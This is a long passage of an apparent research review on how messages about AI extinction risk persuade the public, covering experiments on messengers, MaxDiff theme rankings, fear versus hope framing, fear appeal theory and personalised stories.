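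The two versions in each pair had almost identical wording, but one cited a scientist or scientific study and the other cited a news article. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows the difference from the control group's average, in points.

| Outcome | Control average | Positive, scientist | Positive, news | Negative, scientist | Negative, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
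| Belief that AI will help the environment | 8.5 | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |

The content of the text had a large effect on beliefs. With the two sources combined, the positive text raised belief in AI's environmental benefits by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4 points. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of roughly 57 points, so the effects are about 0.36 and 0.51 standard deviations. Some of this must be simple comprehension, because people answered a question about AI's effect on the environment just after reading about it.

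Policy views changed less. The positive text raised support for subsidies by 15.4 points, or about 0.28 standard deviations. The negative text lowered it by 6.3 points, but that result is statistically significant only after adjusting for people's age, AI use and other traits.

The negative text raised support for regulation by 5.4 points and the positive text lowered it by 4.2, each about a tenth of a standard deviation. The abstract reports the decrease as a finding, but it wasn't significant (p = 0.069) even on the lenient, preregistered one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The increase was significant on that test (p = 0.027) but would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.053).

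The positive and negative texts pushed opinion about as far apart when they cited a scientist as when they cited a news article. If people gave more weight to scientists, citing one should have widened the gap. On beliefs about the environment, the gap between the two texts was 48.8 points with a scientist as the source and 51.1 with a news article. On regulation, the gaps were 10.1 and 9.3.

The only significant difference between the sources was that the positive text increased people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge by 9 points more when it cited scientists (p = 0.036). But the study's 14 outcomes and two texts allow 28 comparisons of sources, so one significant result is no more than we would expect by chance.

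The evidence on regulation is less conclusive. In both pairs, people who read the scientist version supported regulation more, by 3.5 points after the positive text and 4.3 after the negative one. The average of these is 3.9. With a standard error of about 3.3 on each, the margin of error on the average is roughly

1.96 × 3.3 / √2 ≈ 4.6.

The messenger may therefore have made no difference, or a difference of up to 8 points, which is more than the estimated effect of either text. Brodeur and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, or about 10 points on this scale.

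An earlier study of home heating, which they cite, also found that the content mattered and the messenger didn't.

### From energy use to extinction

The same may not hold for warnings of extinction. A text about electricity can compare a figure with Ireland's consumption, and readers can find that convincing without thinking much about who calculated it. Because no one can measure the chance that AI will kill everyone, readers who can't judge the argument themselves may have to judge the person making it, which would make the messenger more important.

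Brodeur and colleagues also compared two sources with no obvious stake in the matter. The news version named no newspaper, and its figures clearly came from research, so readers may have attributed them to scientists in both versions. Comparing a university scientist with the head of an AI company would provide a much sharper contrast.

The question closest to extinction risk was about AI's impact on humanity. The negative text, which was about electricity, lowered these ratings by 10.1 points when it cited a scientist and by 10.9 when it cited the news. With either source, it made people more pessimistic about AI in general. But respondents could have taken "impact on humanity" to mean anything from job losses to extinction.

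The participants may also have been unusually favourable to AI. The control group leaned slightly towards the view that AI would help the environment, whereas AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found Americans nearly twice as likely to say AI would do more to hurt the environment than to help it.

An informal poll by the research group AI Impacts included an appeal to expert opinion among eleven arguments about extinction risk. According to *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, respondents estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of the arguments, then estimated it again. The arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 points on average, and the argument that experts are worried was the least effective.

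That looks like evidence against relying on experts, but a commenter on the post suggested that expert opinion may have persuaded people in the opposite direction from the one campaigners want. The argument implied that experts put the chance at around 5 percent, while the respondents' own estimates had a median of 11 percent and an average of 24, so someone who trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate. The result could also be noise, since there were only about 45 people per argument. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy about AI making music, and its results looked much like the others'.

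### Company heads who warn about their own products

When the head of an AI company says that AI could end humanity, listeners can take it as candour or as marketing. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reports both interpretations, though mostly of warnings about job losses and social disruption. On the marketing view, describing AI as immensely powerful and dangerous appeals to investors because it suggests that only a few companies can build it safely. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called the warnings "part fundraising" and "part justifying their existence". Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives argue that the warnings reflect genuine concern.

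A simple calculation shows how much depends on which view the listener starts with. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a company head does or doesn't believe AI is dangerous, and that one who believes it would say so publicly 60 percent of the time. If warnings are bad for business, a head who doesn't believe it would rarely issue one, perhaps 5 percent of the time. After hearing a warning, the listener should put the chance that it is sincere at

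0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92 percent.

If warnings attract investors, an insincere head might issue one 40 percent of the time. The chance of sincerity is then

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40) = 60 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same words can persuade one person and barely affect another. They cover only whether the speaker is sincere, and a sincere company head can still be wrong.

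The available facts don't clearly support either view. Several AI company heads privately told Axios that they feared a public backlash strong enough to power a movement to ban AI, so the warnings do seem to have a downside for the companies. But Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 while Amodei was arguing that responsible companies should build the most powerful AI before careless ones do. The same warning can hurt a company with consumers and help it with investors, and a company head who sincerely believes the warning could still benefit from it.

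*Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* contrasts the heads of the leading AI companies, who have warned of extinction, with the heads of the largest technology companies, most of whom were dismissing the idea even though they also had AI to sell. This counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory, that talk of extinction helps the whole industry. A narrower version could still be true, that such talk mainly helps specialist companies that present themselves as the careful ones.

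Neither Engagious's script nor YouGov's pause question, which cited technology leaders, tested these two readings. Researchers could test them directly by showing all participants the same warning from a company head and telling only half that such warnings help the company raise money.

### Whom people say they trust

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a nationally representative American panel to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated each group on 13 items from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. AI scientists had the lowest ratings overall. The table shows four of the items.

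| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the low overall rating mainly to prudence, specifically the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. AI scientists got their lowest score on that item. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar worry, with 69.5 percent of Americans agreeing that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences.

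In 2025, the largest gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was on trustworthiness, at 0.59 points, compared with 0.52 for unintended consequences and 0.26 for competence. Americans seem to doubt AI scientists' intentions more than their ability, which would be a problem for messengers whose main credential is having built the technology.

The Future of Life Institute's survey seems to suggest the opposite. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and published the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies and AI researchers at non-profits. The institute reports in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 69 percent chose AI researchers or international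 bodies, and that far fewer chose AI companies and their leaders.

The two surveys are compatible because they made different comparisons. Walter and colleagues compared AI scientists with other scientists, while the institute's survey compared AI researchers with companies and other sources of advice. The phrase "AI scientists" may also make people think of company employees, whereas "AI researchers at universities" excludes them. The 69 percent combines several answer options, so it isn't comparable to the figure for any single group.

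One in five people in the institute's survey trusted nobody on AI safety, and 30 percent of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact said the same. Campaigners may find that many of the most worried people don't trust any spokesperson. People who knew least about AI's current abilities trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at non-profits.

Distrust of AI companies is widespread in other polls too. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters by the American advocacy group Demand Progress, 12 percent trusted the companies to give safety enough priority and 70 percent distrusted them.

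None of these surveys measured persuasion. People may ignore university researchers they say they trust, or remember a frightening warning from a company head they distrust. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, before anyone read a text, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from news media at 47. Yet the texts from the two sources changed people's beliefs by nearly the same amount. The researchers had planned to check whether people were more influenced by sources they trusted more, but they left that analysis for future work.

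### Party cues

*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) studied how messengers affect American opinion on international issues. On some issues, any expert could shift opinion, even one from the opposing side, but on others only messages from a political party could.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* attributes legislators' early bipartisan support for AI policy partly to the lack of established partisan positions. In Walter and colleagues' 2025 data, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general. Views of AI may be growing more partisan. The Washington Times (May 2026) reported an Axios Harris poll in which Republicans viewed AI companies more favourably than Democrats did, although the parties' views had been about the same in 2024. Experiments conducted before that split could therefore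 underestimate how much the messenger matters now.

Few experiments have varied the political party in messages about AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes one in which people read about a party's deceptive use of AI. Reading about it raised support for halting AI development, which 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats in the control group favoured. But the researchers varied who had misused AI, not who was warning about it.

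Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes "preemption", the federal blocking of state AI laws. They randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for that candidate. In the states where Donald Trump did best, both Republican and Democratic voters were less likely to vote for Republican candidates who supported preemption. Republican candidates in other states did not lose support for that position. The experiment tested how a position on AI changes people's views of a politician, so it doesn't show whether a politician can change people's views on AI.

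No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear an AI warning from a company head, a whistleblower or an independent scientist. Toscano and Stone did half of what such a test needs by showing people statements by public figures without the names. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment", 44 percent with Republican senator Josh Hawley's that AI works against the working man, and 38 percent with Altman's that AI's scientific gains will be enormous. Showing the same statements with the names to a second random group would measure how much each name raises or lowers agreement.

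## Ranking themes: jobs, children and extinction in a US message test

In October 2025, three organisations that want stronger rules for AI asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages about its dangers. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. The test measured which messages people preferred but not whether any message changed people's views.

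The organisations were the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses media and data to raise awareness of AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Trippenbach and colleagues consider extinction a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail. But three months before the test, the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) had presented relationships, children and jobs as the subjects that would move people to act.

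### How maximum difference scaling works

The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length but varied the tactics, which included stating a risk, appealing to consensus and telling a story. One mental health message read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

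They then used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which works as follows:

1. A computer picks 4 of the 18 messages at random and shows them on one screen.
2. The respondent chooses the most compelling and the least compelling of the four.
3. The respondent does the same with new random sets, for 15 screens in all.
4. The researchers compare how often people chose each message as best and as worst.

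If someone picks message A as the best of four and D as the worst, they must prefer A to the other three, and B and C to D. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

Each person sees 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats, so any one message appears about

60 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times.

Across 1,063 people, each message appears about 3,500 times. The simplest score subtracts the "worst" choices from the "best" choices and divides by the number of appearances. With invented counts, a jobs message and an extinction message might score

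- jobs: (1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.20
- extinction: (650 − 1,175) / 3,500 = −0.15

A score of zero means people chose the message as best and as worst equally often. Analysts often fit a statistical model instead of using these counts, but the logic is the same.

Trippenbach and colleagues prefer forced choices to rating scales because many people rate everything highly, which makes the messages hard to tell apart, and some people rate more harshly than others. Choosing a best and a worst message avoids both problems and is easier than ranking 18 messages. It also resembles real-life choices, where people can't prioritize everything.

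These are good reasons to use MaxDiff for choosing between messages. But every screen produces one "best" and one "worst", so some theme must come last even if all 18 messages are persuasive. The scores can also exaggerate small differences. If everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling than the extinction message, they would prefer it every time the two appeared together, just as they would if they found the extinction message ridiculous.

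### What people chose

The jobs theme had the highest average score. The children theme also scored well, and its three messages differed least from one another. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. People were more likely to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. These results are less uniform than the abstract's statement that it did worst "across all demographics".

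The sample was large enough to rank these 18 messages, and the researchers weighted it by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. The small number of messages is a bigger weakness, because a single message can shift a theme's average. Two of the three mental health messages averaged zero, but the line about the AI therapist did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme. If two messages in a theme of three score zero and the third scores −0.30, the theme averages −0.10.

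Poor wording could also have weakened the extinction messages. According to *What's at stake in political messaging?*, a thesis based on large randomised experiments, one campaign message can be many times more effective than another with the same goal. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few of the possible messages.

Their focus groups also raise a doubt about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of political action as a response to the risk to their own. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs may therefore seem compelling without prompting people to contact a politician.

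### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations, all from general psychology:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious. They respond by defending their self-esteem and existing beliefs, and may dismiss or avoid the message.
- **Underestimating exponential growth.** Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, far more than most people would guess. If AI helps to build better AI, its progress could compound in a similar way, and people who don't expect this may find the warnings unrealistic.
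- **Lack of personal reference.** People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, but many people have feared losing a job or worried about a child.

The authors acknowledge that they are inferring these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for them on AI. The message test can't provide that evidence because it only recorded which messages people chose. The third explanation also stretches research on memory to cover political engagement.

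The ranking fits these explanations only partly. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too. But they did better than messages about inequality and mental health, even though those subjects are closer to most people's daily lives.

Other evidence on personal reference is mixed. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, 43 percent of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4 percent were more concerned about themselves. People can evidently worry about AI without feeling personally threatened, though they may need to feel that threat before they act.

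An experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* gives some support to the authors' argument for concrete messages. Stories about AI harms raised concern whether they described an identifiable victim or gave statistics, but those with a victim raised it more. In the MaxDiff test, however, storytelling did worse than plainly stating a risk. A single line has little room for a story, and people may also underestimate how much stories affect them.

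Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to dismiss the message "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The newcomers surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did not dismiss it, but they had chosen to attend a talk about the book with that title.

### AI's low rank among public problems

The authors' broader aim is to raise AI's salience, meaning how high people rank it among the problems they care about. They argue that lobbyists and officials have more influence over policy when the public ranks an issue low.

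In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. Yet when asked about AI, 60 percent were concerned about it replacing human relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs.

This low ranking is for AI as a whole, so it doesn't show that extinction is a worse campaign subject than jobs. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, about the same share as for relationships and jobs.

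The authors also point out that three years of prominent extinction warnings have not produced a mass movement, but nobody knows how the public would have ranked AI without those warnings. They also cite Google search data, in which interest in "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" and "AI suicide" rose together in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. That suggests a concrete tragedy can draw attention to regulation, but it is one case, and the authors call search data a limited measure of salience.

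AI may have become a higher public priority since then. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. The two surveys used different questions and mostly different countries, so they can't be compared to measure the size of any rise.

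Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two groups, Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians. They found these groups by sorting the five-country respondents by attitude, then looking for people who were both worried about AI and politically active. They are sensible targets for a campaign, but that doesn't show that messages about jobs or children would move them further.

The authors hope that pressure over present harms will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and other rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that politicians might stop at narrow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

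### Judged and actual persuasiveness

As in any message ranking, people may have chosen messages they already agreed with. Someone who fears for her job might always choose the jobs message without changing her views. She might find an extinction warning less appealing but learn something new from it. The MaxDiff test had no control group, so it can't show whether a message changed anyone's views. Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments found that extinction headlines did change beliefs about what AI could do, so calling such messages ineffective in general goes too far.

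Researchers disagree about how well people's judgments of a message predict its effects. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, critics reply that a correlation between individuals' answers doesn't show which message works better.

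To see why, suppose three people read a jobs message and three others read an extinction message. Each person rates the message from 0 to 10, then rates their support for regulating AI on the same scale.

| Message | Ratings of the message | Average | Support for regulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 9, 7, 5 | 7 | 8, 6, 4 | 6 |
| Extinction | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 9, 7, 5 | 7 |

Across all six people, the correlation between the two ratings is 0.83, which could arise because people who already favour regulation like any message that supports it. The jobs message has the higher average rating, but support for regulation is higher after the extinction message. In a large randomised experiment with this pattern, a campaigner who relied on people's ratings of the messages would choose the less persuasive message.

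Across 151 pairs of messages, the one people judged more persuasive was more effective 58 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Such judgments therefore give campaigners little help in choosing between two messages.

Some newer evidence is more favourable. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, ran a randomised trial of anti-vaping advertisements. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted*, advertisements that participants judged more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. But people who like anti-vaping advertisements may have been less drawn to vaping from the beginning, so such a study has to compare advertisements with each other to answer the critics fully.

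The most direct support for MaxDiff itself comes from two American political organisations. Data for Progress' *MaxDiff for Message and Policy Testing* reports that the method compares well with rating scales, rankings and randomised trials within surveys, based on work with Priorities USA in autumn 2021. Priorities USA's *New Study Gives Progressives an Advantage on Policy Messaging* describes that work, which tested nearly a dozen messages in favour of one spending bill, the Build Back Better Act.

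All of those messages had the same goal. Warnings about jobs and extinction may lead people to support different policies, such as retraining schemes or limits on the most powerful models, so which message is more persuasive could depend on the policy. Data for Progress presents MaxDiff as a way to decide what to say about a given topic, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues used it to choose the topic.

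A randomised experiment would be a better way to decide, and researchers wouldn't necessarily have to measure behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* drew on 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

The drawback is the sample size. Detecting a standardised difference of 0.1 takes 1,570 people per group, so six themes and a control group would require about 11,000 people, ten times as many as in the MaxDiff test. But with that many people, researchers could also test ten or more messages per theme instead of three, so one bad message about a therapist would matter much less.

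## Fear and hope in extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that extinction warnings fail partly because people avoid thinking about their own death. Their message test couldn't be used to check this, but an earlier experiment came closer to doing so by comparing frightening and hopeful articles about the same catastrophe. The frightening article made people more worried about AI, and there was little sign that they avoided its message.

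### Three articles about one catastrophe

Johanna Roniger ran the experiment for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. Each article warned that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or humans lost control of them. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them rather than the benefits of AI, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

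Participants rated the risk of an existential catastrophe from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article, and the differences between groups were statistically significant. Among those who read the fear article, 9 percent chose the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share choosing the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. If each group had about 300 people, the margin of error on the 7-point gap in highest ratings is about 3.6 points.

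The results for policy are less clear. Roniger reused Rethink Priorities' question about whether a federal agency should regulate AI. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. With 300 people per group, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a standardised difference of about 0.23, so it could easily have missed a smaller advantage for hope.

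The fear article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, but Roniger doesn't say whether that effect was significantly larger than the other two articles' effects. Readers of the fear article and readers of the hope article were also slightly more inclined than the control group to look up more information and to start a conversation about AI's risks.

Roniger also measured what people felt and believed after reading. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, whichever article they had read. The hope article caused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by convincing readers that regulation would work. Readers also found it more credible than the fear article.

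Different articles can produce similar support for regulation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra point of fear adds 0.2 points of support and each extra point of belief that regulation works adds 0.3.

| Article | Rise in fear | Rise in belief that regulation works | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 1.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Mixed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Hope | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

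Hope may affect support for a pause differently. People who felt more hopeful supported one less, perhaps because they took the article as reassurance that someone was already dealing with the problem.

These explanations are less certain than the effects of the articles, because Roniger randomised the articles but not the emotions or beliefs. People who already worried about AI may have felt more fear while reading and also favoured regulation from the start. Roniger used only one article per tone, so other differences in the writing could matter too, as she acknowledged to a commenter. She also said she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

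### A threat and a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a danger and recommending a way to avoid it. The communication researcher Kim Witte developed one of the main theories of how such messages work, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). According to her later account in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), people respond in steps:

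1. They judge the threat, meaning how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they judge whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If they think they can avert the danger, they try to control it by changing their attitudes or behaviour. If the threat seems to outweigh anything they can do, they control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the message as manipulation.

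Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will wear it, while someone who thinks it's too late to prevent cancer may try not to think about it at all. The theory also implies that making a message more frightening can backfire if the remedy doesn't become more convincing too, because the threat may then seem too great for the remedy to handle.

A poll near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident illustrates why the remedy matters. Witte reports that 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened. The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement on extinction offers no such measures, so by this theory it could frighten some readers without giving them anything to do about it.

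Roniger's results fit the theory only partly. The belief that regulation would work seems to have helped the hope article, as the theory predicts. But the mixed article did not have a significantly stronger effect on support for regulation than the others. The theory predicts that it should have had the strongest effect, because it described the threat and then the efforts to reduce it, which made it the closest to the message Witte recommends.

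The theory also needs some adjustment when applied to politics. Witte counts angry protests by people living near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, because the protesters are reacting against the message or the authorities instead of taking the recommended precautions. But a group campaigning for AI regulation might want angry protests.

Research on health and safety messages offers considerable evidence that fear appeals work. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people and found an average standardised effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Messages worked better when they assured people that the recommended action was effective or that they could carry it out. Messages without this assurance had weaker effects but did not backfire on average.

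Some people may still have reacted defensively, since the average can move in the intended direction even when some people react that way. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found the most defensive responses when a strong fear appeal came with a weak case that people could avert the danger.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of assurance across 158 comparisons. Fear appeals had a stronger effect on intentions and behaviour when they explained that the recommended response worked, but telling people they were capable of it made no detectable difference. This matches Roniger's finding that belief in regulation mattered. However, telling people they are capable does not necessarily make them feel capable. An earlier review, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, found a large effect of 0.98 for interventions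 that raised people's belief in both the response and their own ability to carry it out, although this came from only seven comparisons.

Most of these messages asked people to protect their own health, for example by getting vaccinated. Nobody can protect themselves from AI extinction this way, and a single voter has little control over whether Congress regulates AI. People need almost no self-efficacy to tell a pollster they support regulation, but a lot to organise a campaign for it.

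Even in health research, there can be little evidence on behaviour. Of the 54 articles reviewed in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to uptake.

### Real articles and videos in 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats to humanity, had already tested real news items about AI extinction. In December 2022 it recruited 500 American and Dutch participants through Prolific, in ten groups of 50. Each group read an article or watched a video and answered the same questions before and after. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, reports that participants' average estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The rise was 4.8 points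 larger for videos than for articles.

The Observatory also asked people to rank the events most likely to cause extinction. After seeing an item about AI, 40 percent ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time. Few had named AI at the start, so most of these people must have added it after seeing the item. Their answers may reflect little more than memory of something they had seen minutes earlier. Like the surveys at the Harvard event, the study had no control group.

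A second round in April 2023 tested seven media items on 350 people in the United States. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-Risk in the News*, concern about AI rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Time* article calling for AI development to be shut down raised average extinction estimates the most, by 11 points. Two Fox News items raised concern the least, and the Observatory suggests this was because people trusted Fox less than the other outlets. But one was a video about the White House's response to concerns about AI, so it may simply have made a weaker case for extinction risk.

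In the second round, reported in the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the share saying that AI laboratories should pause for at least six months rose from 24 to 39 percent. It ended highest, at 54 percent, among people who had seen items from CNN and CNBC that explicitly argued for a pause.

The article that raised extinction estimates most was not among the two with the highest support for a pause. That fits the idea that a warning works better with a specific remedy, but people may just have repeated the policy they had heard recommended. The groups were also small (with 50 people, the margin of error on 54 percent is about 14 points) and may have started with different levels of support.

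### Stories about the reader's own life

Extinction warnings may also fail because people can't relate them to their own lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested whether AI could make other distant risks feel more personal. Their system asks people about their circumstances and writes the opening of a story in which the risk affects them. People then continue the story, and the system suggests short continuations whenever they pause.

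The researchers ran two preregistered US experiments, one on science funding with 1,007 people and one on satellite cybersecurity with 894. In the first, one group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, one group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. The researchers compared these groups with people who read an expert-written story on the same subject and people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

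The table shows how much the personalised stories raised two outcomes, in standard deviations.

| Outcome and topic | Compared with expert story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the issue is close, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Feeling that the issue is close, satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Policy support, satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

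The stories made satellites and science funding feel closer by similar amounts, but affected policy support much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had more settled opinions on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. The two experiments also measured policy support with different questions, which makes the comparison less certain.

Subtracting the two columns gives a rough estimate of the effect of the expert-written stories alone. They made the issues feel closer by 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations, but changed policy support by only −0.06 and 0.13. Evidently, people can start to see an issue as relevant to their lives without changing their minds about policy.

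The stories in the first experiment also differed in emotional tone. The expert-written story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, while the personalised stories were about delayed care. The difference in their effects could therefore come partly from comparing a success with a loss. In the satellite experiment, both stories were negative.

Neither experiment was about AI risk; both only used AI to write the stories. The method might work for the early stages of losing control of AI, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital, but nobody would be left to describe the aftermath of human extinction. Some participants found even the satellite attack hard to believe, and one called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Of the substantive complaints in that experiment, 37 percent were about implausibility, and another 17 percent were that the story described personal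 disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how policy could prevent it. By Witte's theory, a story that doesn't explain how policy could prevent the disruption gives readers a threat without a remedy.

### Do people shut out messages about their own death?

In Roniger's study, far fewer participants rated the risk of extinction as extremely low after reading the fear article than in the control group. If people shut out warnings of extinction, some of the article's readers should have denied the risk. The only hint of a defensive reaction is that they found the article less credible, and they may just have noticed that it was one-sided.

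The Harvard surveys in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* add a little evidence against avoidance. People whose estimates of the risk rose also tended to become more confident in those estimates, though the correlation was modest (0.29) and the audience was self-selected.

Health research supports the same conclusion. Terror management theory, on which Trippenbach and colleagues rely, predicts that mentioning death makes a fear appeal less effective when the appeal asks people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, and more effective when the recommended behaviour boosts self-esteem, as dieting might. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested both predictions across 248 studies, 89 of which mentioned death, and found support for neither.

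The theory's broader claim, that reminders of death change how people think and behave, is disputed. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) examined a literature of more than 600 studies and described the evidence from recent replication attempts as conflicting.

These results make it unlikely that most people reject an extinction message once they have read it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people would choose to read it. Survey participants are usually paid to read what researchers give them, while anyone else can scroll past a frightening headline. Roniger's readers said they were more willing to look up information about AI's risks, but she didn't check whether they did. People may therefore avoid extinction messages in daily life but find them persuasive when they read them. That would also fit the low ranking of extinction messages in the test by Trippenbach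 and colleagues.

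## From opinion to action: political narratives and real petitions

People persuaded by a message about AI may still not act on it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Giacomo Battiston, Federico Boffa, Eugenio Levi, Alberto Parmigiani and Steven Stillman tested messages about AI's economic effects on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, then offered them real petitions to sign. One message made people more likely to want politicians to act on AI, but less willing to sign a petition about it. None of the messages mentioned extinction. The Rockwool Foundation Berlin, an economics research institute, published the preregistered experiment as a discussion paper in March 2026.

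### Three statements by an invented politician

The survey ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024. A control group read nothing, and each of the other three groups read a short statement by a fictitious politician:

- The optimistic statement, a benefit narrative, predicted higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work. The politician promised to promote automation and AI.
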